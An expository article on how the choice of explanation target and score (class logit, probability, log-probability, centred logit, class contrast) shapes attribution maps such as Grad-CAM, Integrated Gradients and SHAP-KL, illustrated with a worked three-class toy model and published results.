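# Choosing What an Explanation Explains: The Top Class, Another Class or an Intermediate Layer

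## What is an explanation target, and where does it enter the computation?

Attribution methods explain what a machine-learning model did with a particular input by dividing credit among the parts of that input. For a photograph that a network classifies as a sports car, an attribution method produces one number per pixel, usually viewed as a heat map laid over the photograph. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines attribution as the assignment of credit or blame to input features. A pixel can receive blame because it can count against a class as well as for it.

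Credit has to be credit for something, however, and an image classifier does not produce a single number. It produces one for every class, so the output for that photograph contains a high number for "sports car" and lower ones for "convertible", "park bench" and "sloth bear". Someone has to pick the number before any method can divide it. The explanation target is the output or internal quantity that the explanation is about. The score is the single number that comes from the target, and the attribution is the list of contributions to that score, one per input feature or internal unit. (Some papers use "target class" for the correct label in a dataset, which is only one of the things a person might want to explain.)

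### From an image to a ranking of classes

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. An image enters such a network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and usually applies a simple non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The first five layers in this network are convolutional, meaning each unit takes in only a small patch of the layer below. The last layers are fully connected, and the final one has 1,000 units, one per class.

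The raw value of the final unit for class $c$ is that class's logit, $S_c$. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Softmax preserves order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. This top-ranked class is the model's prediction. The ground-truth class is the correct label in the dataset. The two are often the same, but in the network of Simonyan and colleagues they differed for 39.7% of the validation images.

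### Why 1,000 outputs have to become one score

Many attribution methods start from a gradient. The gradient of a number with respect to an image has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the number changes when that pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c \cdot I + b_c$, where the size of the weight on a pixel measures how much the pixel matters for class $c$. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient of $S_c$. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry and takes a single backward pass to compute.

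That single pass covers only one output. For a classifier with 1,000 outputs, the complete set of derivatives is a table with 1,000 rows, called the Jacobian. Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode differentiation, which builds this table one row at a time, according to the documentation of the numerical library JAX. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each row would hold 150,528 numbers, enough for its own heat map. Computing all 1,000 maps would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation, and the user would still have to decide which one to look at.

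PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, raises an error if a user requests a gradient for several outputs at once without further instruction. A thread on its forum named after the error message, *Grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs*, suggests either reducing the outputs to one number first, for example by averaging them, or supplying a weight for each output. No way of reducing 1,000 outputs to one score is neutral. Setting every weight to one, for example, removes the error but makes the sum of the outputs the score. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, that sum is always exactly one, so its gradient is zero at every pixel and the heat map is blank, even for a perfectly confident prediction.

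Methods that do not rely on ordinary gradients also need a target. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution relative to "a specific target neuron $c$" in the output layer, and its comparison of methods shows where $c$ enters each one. Occlusion sets one feature to zero, runs the network again and records the change in the target's output, $S_c$. Every other output changes too, but the method discards those changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output layer, where it gives the target neuron a relevance equal to its own value and every other output neuron a relevance of zero. It then passes relevance backward, layer by layer, to the input. The backward rules are the same for all 1,000 classes, so the user's choice of target enters only in that first assignment.

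In practice, the choice is often one argument in a function call. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, has a `target` option that selects one value per example from the model's output, according to Captum's *FAQ*. With three classes and four images, a user can pass the list 0, 1, 0, 0 to get attributions for class 1 on the second image and class 0 on the others. The user can also explain the sum of several outputs by wrapping the model in a function that adds them.

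A class has several scores that an explanation could target, such as its logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability, and the choice among them also affects the explanation. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the output being explained and the model score as separate items that any attribution claim should specify, since two explanations can concern the same output but explain different scores.

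### Quantity, slice and distribution

An explanation can assign credit to things other than pixels, and it can cover more than one image. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) combines these choices in one definition with three parameters.

The quantity of interest, $f$, defines what the explanation explains. It is a continuous and differentiable function that takes an input and returns one number, such as the network's output for "cat", or its output for "cat" minus its output for "dog".

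The slice, $s$, determines where the explanation places credit. It splits the network at one layer into two functions, $h$ and $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The function $h$ maps the input $x$ to the activations $z$ at that layer, and $g$ maps those activations to the quantity of interest.

The distribution of interest, $P$, determines which inputs the explanation covers. It may cover a single photograph, all photographs of cats or the entire dataset.

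The influence of unit $j$ at the slice is then

$$\chi_j^s(f,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}$ stands for the average over inputs $x$ drawn from $P$. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Take an input $x$ and run the network as far as the slice. Find the rate at which the quantity changes with the activation of unit $j$ at that point. Then average this rate over inputs, weighting each by its probability under $P$.

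Familiar methods are special cases. If the cut comes before the first layer, the "units" are the input features, and if $P$ puts all its weight on one image, the average is a single gradient. When the quantity is a class logit, this is the gradient used in the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. If $P$ instead spreads its weight evenly along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, the result is close to Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that averages gradients along such a line.

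Leino and colleagues also prove that, for input features, this averaged gradient is the only measure that satisfies three conditions. First, in a linear model, a feature's influence must equal its coefficient. Second, if two quantities have the same derivative with respect to a feature everywhere in the distribution, the feature must have the same influence on both. Third, influence over a mixture of distributions must be the corresponding mixture of influences. These conditions are reasonable, but they all take $f$ as given. The theorem applies equally to the logit of the predicted class and the logit of an implausible one, so it does not help in choosing which quantity to explain.

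Later work extends the idea beyond images. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) defines a quantity of interest as any differentiable function of a model's outputs that returns a single number. In its example, a language model fills a blank in a sentence, and the goal is to explain why the missing word should be "is" instead of "are".

An internal unit can be the quantity explained or part of the slice that receives the credit, and separating the two prevents a common confusion. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* distinguishes primary attribution, which divides credit for an output among the input features, from layer attribution, which divides it among the neurons of a layer. In both, the output is the target. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* covers the remaining group, where the target is one hidden neuron and the input features receive the credit for its activation.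 "An explanation at layer 10" could therefore mean either that layer 10 receives the credit or that a unit in layer 10 is being explained.

### The possible targets

Most targets in use fall under one of the following headings.

| Target | Question it answers | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked class | Why did the model predict this class? | The highest logit |
| Ground-truth class | What in the input counts for or against the correct label? | The logit of the labelled class |
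| Any chosen class | What in the input counts for or against this class? | The logit of that class |
| Contrast between classes | Why class A rather than class B? | Logit A minus logit B |
| Whole distribution | What shaped the full set of probabilities? | One number derived from all the probabilities |
| Hidden unit | What in the input activates this unit? | The unit's activation |

The first three rows use the same calculation and differ only in how someone chooses the class. Conventions for this choice vary. Simonyan and colleagues show maps for the top-ranked class, which is also the default quantity of interest in another explanation library, TruLens, according to its documentation page *Attribution Methods*. Ancona and colleagues write that the usual choice is the output neuron of the correct class. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*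 (2021) allows either the correct label or a different class. The top-ranked and ground-truth conventions produce the same map when the model classifies an image correctly. On the 39.7% of validation images that the 2013 network misclassified, they explain two different outputs, and a reader would not know which one was shown if the caption read only "saliency map".

Adding a contrast class can change which features an explanation highlights, even when the model is right. TruLens' *Quantities of Interest* gives the example of a car that a model classifies as a sedan. An explanation of the car class might highlight the tyres, which are a general feature of cars. An explanation of "sedan and not convertible" might highlight the roof, since convertibles have tyres too. The example is an illustration, not a measured result, but it shows why a person might prefer one explanation to the other.

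### Gradient times input, and a model small enough to check by hand

Leino and colleagues measure influence as a sensitivity, which they distinguish from attribution, the amount of the quantity that can be assigned to a particular neuron or feature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor whose capital in ten years will equal 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so a spare dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second. Attribution measures where the money came from, so it ranks the first investment higher even though the second has the larger gradient.

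The calculation that gives the second answer is gradient times input. It multiplies each feature by the derivative of the score with respect to that feature:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, so zero is an implicit point of comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that a feature whose value is close to zero receives little attribution for that reason alone, which suits images with uninformative black backgrounds better than data where zero is an ordinary reading.

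Gradient times input is exactly a feature's contribution when the score is linear, but it can fail badly for a deep network. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a small network with two inputs whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are zero and 0.1 when both are −1. At the second point a ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero and gradient times input assigns no credit, even though changing the inputs from zero to −1 lowered the output by 0.4. Such errors come from the method and can obscure the effect of changing the target.

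A linear model removes that complication. Take three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, all equal to 1, and three classes with these logits:

- A = 2$x_1$ + $x_2$
- B = 2$x_1$ + 0.5$x_3$
- C = 0

The logits for classes A, B and C are 3, 2.5 and 0, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030. A is the top-ranked class, B is also fairly likely, and C is very unlikely.

If the score is logit A, its derivatives with respect to the three features are 2, 1 and 0. Each feature equals 1, so gradient times input is also (2, 1, 0). These contributions add up to 3, the full value of logit A. Two thirds comes from $x_1$ and one third from $x_2$, while $x_3$ contributes nothing because it does not occur in the formula for A. In the terms of Leino and colleagues, the quantity is logit A, the slice is the input itself and the distribution is the single point (1, 1, 1). Other targets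 will give different contributions for the same three features.

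## Should the score be a logit, a probability or a log-probability?

Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities all rank the classes in the same order, but in the toy model the choice among them affects which feature gets the most credit. With the logit of A as the score, $x_1$ gets the most. With the log-probability of A, $x_2$ gets more than six times as much credit as $x_1$, and $x_3$ counts against A.

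### How the softmax changes a gradient

A probability is a share of a total. The probability of A falls when the logit of B rises, even if the logit of A stays where it was. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula separates the two influences:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The derivative of the second term is an average of all the class gradients, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability:

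$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Since the probabilities sum to one, $\nabla S_c$ can move inside the sum:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$$

So the gradient of a log-probability is a weighted sum of differences between the explained class and every other class, with the most weight on the likeliest rivals. The gradient of the probability is the same thing multiplied by $P_c$:

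$$\nabla P_c = P_c \, \nabla \log P_c$$

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reaches the same result by differentiating $P_c$, the probability of class $c$. The derivative is $P_c(1-P_c)$ with respect to the class's own logit and $-P_cP_k$ with respect to the logit of another class $k$.

In the toy model, the gradients of the three logits are (2, 1, 0) for A, (2, 0, 0.5) for B and (0, 0, 0) for C. A minus B is therefore (0, 1, −0.5), and A minus C is (2, 1, 0). B has a probability of 0.366 and C has 0.030, so

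$$0.366 \times (0, 1, -0.5) + 0.030 \times (2, 1, 0) = (0.060,\ 0.396,\ -0.183)$$

All three features equal 1, so this is also gradient times input for the log-probability of A. The first feature raises the logits of A and B equally, so it helps A only against C. Because C has a low probability, the feature's credit drops from 2 to 0.060. The third feature gets negative credit because it supports B.

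Removing the features one at a time gives the same order. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the probability of A from 0.604 to 0.359, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it only to 0.506. Setting $x_3$ to zero raises it to 0.705. Someone who used the logit attribution (2, 1, 0) to explain why the model favours A would wrongly rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ and miss the effect of $x_3$.

Multiplying the log-probability attribution by $P_c = 0.604$ gives the attribution for the probability, (0.036, 0.239, −0.111). For a single input, this keeps the features in the same order because every value is multiplied by the same positive number. The order can change when a method averages gradients over several inputs, because $P_c$ varies between inputs and those on which the class is unlikely contribute very little to the average.

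### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax discards part of the information in the logits. If some function $g(x)$ is added to all of them, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

The function can depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for every class.

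Adding $g = 5x_3$ to every logit in the toy model changes the logits from 3, 2.5 and 0 to 8, 7.5 and 5 and leaves the probabilities at 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030. The probabilities are also unchanged for every other input, so no test of the model's predictions could distinguish the two versions. But the attribution for logit A changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 5), so $x_3$ goes from receiving no credit to receiving the most. The attribution for the log-probability is still (0.060, 0.396, −0.183), because $g$ cancels in the difference between any two logits.

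Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call individual logit gradients "meaningless on their own" because this property lets anyone give them an arbitrary structure without affecting the loss.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the manipulation on VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They used Grad-CAM, which assigns credit to regions of a convolutional layer by weighting each channel's activation map by the channel's average gradient, adding up the maps and keeping the positive part. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit, which left the network's probabilities unchanged. In their examples, the Grad-CAM map for the logit moved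 to the top-left corner of the image, while the map for the probability did not move.

The alteration needed no retraining, and more training would not remove it. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could use such a change to undermine confidence in a model, and that users would struggle to notice it.

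They also distinguish the effect from the case of a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A heat map over that watermark correctly exposes a fault in the model. In the altered VGG19, the extra term gives the corner no influence on the prediction. The logit map is accurate about the altered logit, which does depend on the corner, but it is a mistake to read the map as an account of the prediction.

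A few images and a hand-made alteration show that this can happen, but not how often. Lerma and Lucas also argue that two ordinary training runs could produce the same probabilities with very different logit gradients. That follows from the algebra, but they do not present a measured case. There is some evidence that ordinary training leaves a large common offset in the logits of language models, and this offset misleads one family of methods (see below).

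### The case for probabilities

The training loss is another reason to prefer probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, equals $-\log P_c$ when $c$ is the correct class, so its gradient is the gradient of the log-probability with the sign reversed. Lerma and Lucas conclude that the gradient of a single probability captures the whole effect of an input on the loss. With logits, the gradients of all of them would be needed.

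They consider the opposite view, that the logits are the real outputs and the probabilities are a user-friendly display. They argue that anyone who holds this view should, to be consistent, also train the network by comparing its logits with desired logits. The closest thing they know of is a loss function that accepts logits but applies the softmax internally, which still amounts to training on probabilities.

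The argument is strongest for the correct class. For any other class $k$, $-\log P_k$ is the loss the network would have had if the label had been $k$, which was not the training objective for that image. Shift invariance applies more broadly, to every class and whether or not the label is known.

### The case for logits

Logits have a large practical advantage because they avoid a problem called saturation. When a network is nearly certain of class $c$, every other $P_k$ is close to zero. Every term in the weighted sum of differences is then close to zero too, so the gradient of the probability vanishes.

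Multiplying all three toy features by ten changes the logits to 30, 25 and 0 and raises the probability of A to 0.993. Gradient times input for the logit grows tenfold, to (20, 10, 0). For the log-probability, it shrinks to about (0, 0.067, −0.033), even though the model has become much surer of A.

Taking the logarithm helps only when the class has a very low probability, because it removes the factor $P_c$, which would otherwise make the gradient tiny. When $P_c$ is close to one, removing it makes almost no difference, and the small weights $P_k$ remain.

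Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves a theorem that carries the algebra over to Grad-CAM heat maps. Let $E_c^{\text{pre}}$ be the map for class $c$ when the score is the logit, and $E_c^{\text{post}}$ the map when the score is the probability, both before the step that removes negative values. Then

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

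The proof uses the chain rule and the fact that averaging a gradient over a map is linear. The result also holds for other activation-map methods that are linear in the gradient. With 1,000 classes, one probability map therefore combines 1,000 logit maps.

In one of Cai's examples, the classifier ResNet-18 is given a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog. The probability map does not, because it subtracts the map for "boxer" with a substantial weight. A region that raises both logits is evidence for the tiger-cat logit, but it does little to make "tiger cat" more probable than "boxer".

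The other photograph shows an axolotl, which the network identifies with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not. Users normally rescale a heat map before viewing it, so faintness alone would not explain the failure. Rounding is probably part of the problem, since 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability that close to one as exactly one, which makes the class's own term in the gradient zero.

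Cai's remedy is to add the two scores together:

$$U = S_c + \log P_c$$

In the combined score, the logit term keeps the heat map from vanishing when the class's probability is near 1, and the log-probability term subtracts the contributions of competing classes. Cai compared the logit, the probability and the combined score using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, explaining the predicted class for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One measure masks each image with its heat map and records the average percentage drop in the class's probability, where a smaller drop is better. The drop was 30.2% for the logit, 32.6% for the probability and 18.7% for the combined score. A second measure removes the highlighted parts instead, so a larger drop is better. That drop was 42.2% for the logit, 38.9% for the probability and 51.9% for the combined score.

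The improvement is less clear than these numbers suggest. Heat maps from the combined score were also more extensive, with a total intensity of 38.7 on Cai's scale against 27.6 for the logit. A map that covers more of the image will tend to preserve more of the prediction when used as a mask, and to destroy more of it when removed. (The figures for the combined score also match those that Cai reports elsewhere for a different method, ShapleyCAM, although Grad-CAM's own figures are almost the same.)

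Another weakness of the combined score is that it contains a bare logit, so adding the same term to every logit changes the score. In the toy model it gives (2.060, 1.396, −0.183), and adding $5x_3$ to every logit raises the last number to 4.817.

### Does the method decide the score?

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but their advice depends on the method. Grad-CAM and its close relatives use the gradient only at the actual image, so saturation can ruin their results, and they may do better with logits. Methods such as Integrated Gradients and RSI Grad-CAM, a path-based variant of Grad-CAM, collect gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. Saturation affects them less because the output probability is usually far from 0 and 1 somewhere along the path. For these methods, Lerma and Lucas expect probabilities to give more robust results.

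The toy model with its features multiplied by ten shows why a path helps. At the input (10, 10, 10), the gradient of the log-probability is tiny. But the log-probability of A rises along the path from −1.099 at an all-zero input, where each class has a probability of one third, to −0.007 at the actual input. The contributions in Integrated Gradients add up to this change, so they total 1.092.

The paper's introduction states that Integrated Gradients "is bound to use post-softmax scores only", because with logits it would no longer be model-agnostic. The conclusion makes a weaker claim, that path methods may yield more robust results with probabilities.

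The strict version of the requirement is hard to defend. Applied to logit A in the original toy model, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives (2, 1, 0), which adds up to the logit's rise from 0 to 3. After the shift by $5x_3$, it gives (2, 1, 5), which adds up to the new logit's rise from 0 to 8. The method therefore explains each logit completely, but it doesn't guarantee identical attributions for two networks with identical probabilities. Anyone who treats the logits as the network's output would reply that these are two different networks and that the method is right to treat them differently. So the requirement holds only for a user who has already decided that the prediction means the probabilities.

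Many classifiers written in PyTorch return logits, because the loss function applies the softmax during training. Running Captum's Integrated Gradients on such a classifier therefore explains a logit unless the user adds a softmax.

There is also some experimental evidence against the advice. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, retrained classifiers so that a trigger pattern in the image controlled the prediction, so they knew which pixels should get the credit. They then used each attribution map to guide the replacement of pixels in the triggered image with pixels from the clean one. Methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained logits, and Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite for both groups.

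Cai found the opposite for Grad-CAM, with logits doing slightly better on both masking measures. Yang and colleagues used models in which one planted pattern drives the prediction, whereas Cai used ordinary photographs, some with several objects, and this difference may matter. Neither result supports a general rule about which score a type of method needs.

The log-probability has had less attention. Lerma and Lucas call it a third option that may deserve study, and they report preliminary tests in which it seldom produced maps noticeably different from those for the probability. In their example, the difference is barely visible for Grad-CAM but appears for RSI Grad-CAM. The formulas explain this. At a single image, the two gradients differ only by the factor $P_c$, which disappears when the map is rescaled. Along a path, $P_c$ changes from step to step, so the two scores weight the steps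 differently. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the log-probability is a good score for Grad-CAM, since its maps could hardly have differed from those for the probability.

### Centred logits in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) needed a single score to compare several attribution methods on GPT-2, and found the raw logit unsuitable.

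The raw logit of the token being explained is around −100 in GPT-2, even though the token is the model's top prediction. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences for which this was true and the token's probability was at least 0.1, so every other logit was even lower. Most of the −100 is an offset shared by the whole vocabulary, which cancels out in the softmax.

Adding a constant to the score doesn't change its gradient, but it does change the result of layer-wise relevance propagation, where the relevance values add up to the score. If the score is −100, the method distributes a large negative total, and tokens that supported the prediction can appear as evidence against it. In Chen and colleagues' test, the total relevance was negative on 99.5% of examples.

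They measured the damage by removing input tokens in order of relevance while tracking the probability of the predicted token. A method passes on a sentence if the probability stays higher, over the whole sequence of removals, when the least relevant tokens go first than when the most relevant do. A random ranking passes about half the time. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for models with attention layers, passed on only 6% of sentences when it started from the raw logit, which means its ranking was mostly reversed. With a corrected score, it passed on 99% of the 300 sentences in the main experiment.

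The correction is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the mean-centred logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t - \bar{z} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (z_t - z_k)$$

where $z$ stands for a logit. Written as a sum of differences, it has the same structure as the gradient of the log-probability, except that every rival has the weight $1/n$ instead of its probability. Anything added to all the logits cancels, and the weights do not vanish when the model becomes certain. The table applies the scores to class A in the toy model at its original input.

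| Score for class A | Weight on the difference from class $k$ | Attribution to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | $x_3$ after adding $5x_3$ to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No comparison | 2, 1, 0 | 5 |
| Probability | $P_A P_k$ | 0.036, 0.239, −0.111 | −0.111 |
| Log-probability | $P_k$ | 0.060, 0.396, −0.183 | −0.183 |
| Mean-centred logit | $1/n$ | 0.667, 0.667, −0.167 | −0.167 |

The mean-centred logit weights all rivals equally, so the implausible class C counts as much as the serious rival B. As a result, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get the same credit, although removing $x_2$ lowers the probability of A far more. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, equal weighting puts almost all the weight on implausible rivals.

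Chen and colleagues write that centring makes a component's credit measure how much it raises the token's probability, but this is only approximately true. A component that adds 1 to the token's logit, 2 to the logit of its closest competitor and nothing to the rest would receive positive credit, even though it could well make the token less likely. When there is an obvious competitor, as when a sentence could end with either of two names, Chen and colleagues instead use the difference between the two logits, which needs no centring because a common offset cancels.

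## What does explaining the top-ranked class show, and what does it hide?

All the toy model's attributions so far have explained class A, because A has the highest probability. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) describes the predicted class and the ground-truth class as the two typical options for which class to explain.

The predicted class is a convenient default to explain. Users see it and may act on it, and software can find it by taking the largest output. Every input has a predicted class, including unlabelled inputs, which make up most of what a model processes once it is in use. Explaining this class shows what in the input led the model to predict it.

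Explaining the ground-truth class requires a label, and whenever the model is wrong, it means explaining a different class from the top-ranked one. Suppose the correct label for the toy input is B. The earlier attribution for the log-probability of A, (0.060, 0.396, −0.183), shows that $x_2$ is mainly responsible for the error. The attribution for the log-probability of B is (0.060, −0.604, 0.317), so $x_3$ raised the log-probability of the correct class, but $x_2$ lowered it by more. A developer looking for the cause of the error would want both attributions, but a clinician using the model on a new patient can only have the first, because the clinician doesn't yet know the correct label.

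Using the label also has a less obvious drawback, since the explanation then contains information the model never had. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows how this information can reach the reader and why explaining the predicted class solves only part of the problem.

### What happens when only the supporting features are shown

People rarely read a whole attribution. They look at the brightest part of a heat map or the ten highest-scoring words, and Grad-CAM removes negative values before anyone sees the map. In the toy model, someone who selects only the features with positive credit for A keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and drops $x_3$. Without $x_3$, the probability of A rises from 0.604 to 0.705. The full attribution correctly included a negative value for $x_3$, but leaving it out made the prediction look safer than it was.

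Jethani and colleagues illustrate the risk with two hypothetical patients. The first has a 55% chance of readmission, based on a discharge summary that includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". If an explanation of "readmission" leaves out "denies", the patient may appear to have an 80% chance. In the second example, a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician with little time reads only the highlighted parts of the notes. Those parts could omit findings that lower the risk and might also have affected the patient's care.

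### Grading an explanation by what it predicts

Jethani and colleagues treat an attribution as a ranking of features and an explanation as the top $n$% of those features. They grade a subset by how well it predicts the correct label. A classifier trained on complete inputs may behave oddly when most of an input is missing, so they train a second model, called the surrogate, on inputs with random subsets of features masked. A perfect surrogate would output $F(y \mid x_S)$, the true distribution of the label $y$ given only the features in subset $S$.

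Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 and plotting the average log-probability of the correct labels gives an inclusion curve. The area under it is

$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \text{Unif}(0,100)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim F}\left[\log p_{\text{surr}}\big(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n}\big)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{surr}}$ is the surrogate's output and $x_{\text{top}_n}$ is the input with everything outside the top $n$% masked. The values are negative, and values closer to zero are better. A good ranking produces a curve that rises early. With a perfect surrogate, the curve should never rise above its level for the complete input, since part of an input cannot contain more information about the label than the whole. If it does, the extra information came from the way the features were selected.

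### Three lemmas about leaking a class

A method is class-dependent if its attribution $e(x,c)$ differs between at least two classes $c$. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are examples. A class-independent method computes its attribution $e(x)$ from the input alone.

Lemma 1 concerns class-dependent methods that explain the ground-truth class. For some such method, some data distribution and some $n$,

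$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log F\big(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,y))}\big)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y \mid x)\right]$$

so the selected features predict the label better than the complete input does. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. In their proof, $x_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is always one half, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Only $x_1$ is informative. The explanation shows $x_1$ when it points towards the correct label and the useless $x_2$ when it does not. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and the label is 1, the complete input gives the label a probability of 0.35, but $x_2$ alone gives it 0.5. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and the label is 1, the explanation shows $x_1$, and the probability is 0.65 either way. The correct label never becomes less likely and sometimes becomes more likely. Averaged over all cases, the log-probability is −0.549 with one feature and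 −0.650 with both.

By Lemma 2, no class-independent method can leak the correct label, whatever the data. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing an input cannot add information about the label. Lemma 2 also covers an explanation of the predicted class, $e(x,\hat{y})$, because $\hat{y}$ is computed from the input and the explanation therefore depends on the input alone. So a method that leaks the correct label when it explains the ground-truth class cannot, on average, leak it when it explains the top-ranked class.

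But it can still exaggerate the prediction. According to Lemma 3, there are methods for which, on some inputs,

$$F\big(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,\hat{y}))}\big) > F(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The proof uses two binary features and three classes. Class 1 has probability 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Otherwise it has probability 0.5 and the other two classes have 0.25 each, so the prediction is always class 1. The explanation shows $x_1$ when $x_1 = 1$ and shows $x_2$ when $x_1 = 0$.

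| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Share of inputs | Feature shown | Probability of class 1, full input | Probability of class 1, shown feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The lemma is weaker than it may seem, because any explanation that omits informative features will be too confident on some inputs. An explanation that always showed $x_1$, regardless of class, would exaggerate the first case in the same way and understate the second by the same amount. The case with two zeros is more troubling. The 0.9 is the probability of class 1 over all inputs where $x_2 = 0$, and most of those have $x_1 = 1$. But this explanation shows $x_2$ only when $x_1 = 0$, so a reader who knew the rule could work out $x_1$ and return to 0.5. In practice, the main risk comes from methods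 that select features by the sign of their credit, because their errors tend to favour the explained class.

### SHAP-KL

Jethani and colleagues propose an alternative that they call distribution-aware attribution. A distribution-aware method is class-independent and prefers features that keep all the class probabilities close to their values for the complete input. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

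$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ departs from $p$.

SHAP-KL, one of two such methods that they introduce, is a variant of SHAP. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. To find a feature's Shapley value, one adds the feature to different subsets of the other features, records the change in some measure of value each time, and averages the changes. SHAP ordinarily measures a subset $S$ by the output for one class. SHAP-KL uses

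$$v_x(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x_S)\big)$$

so a feature earns credit for bringing the whole distribution closer to the one for the complete input. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output these values in a single pass.

The toy model is small enough that we can compute its Shapley values directly, using the model itself instead of a surrogate and setting missing features to zero. The values are 0.191 for $x_1$, 0.130 for $x_2$ and almost exactly zero for $x_3$.

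| Features kept | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence from the full prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.604 | 0.366 | 0.030 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| $x_1$ | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| $x_2$ | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.170 |

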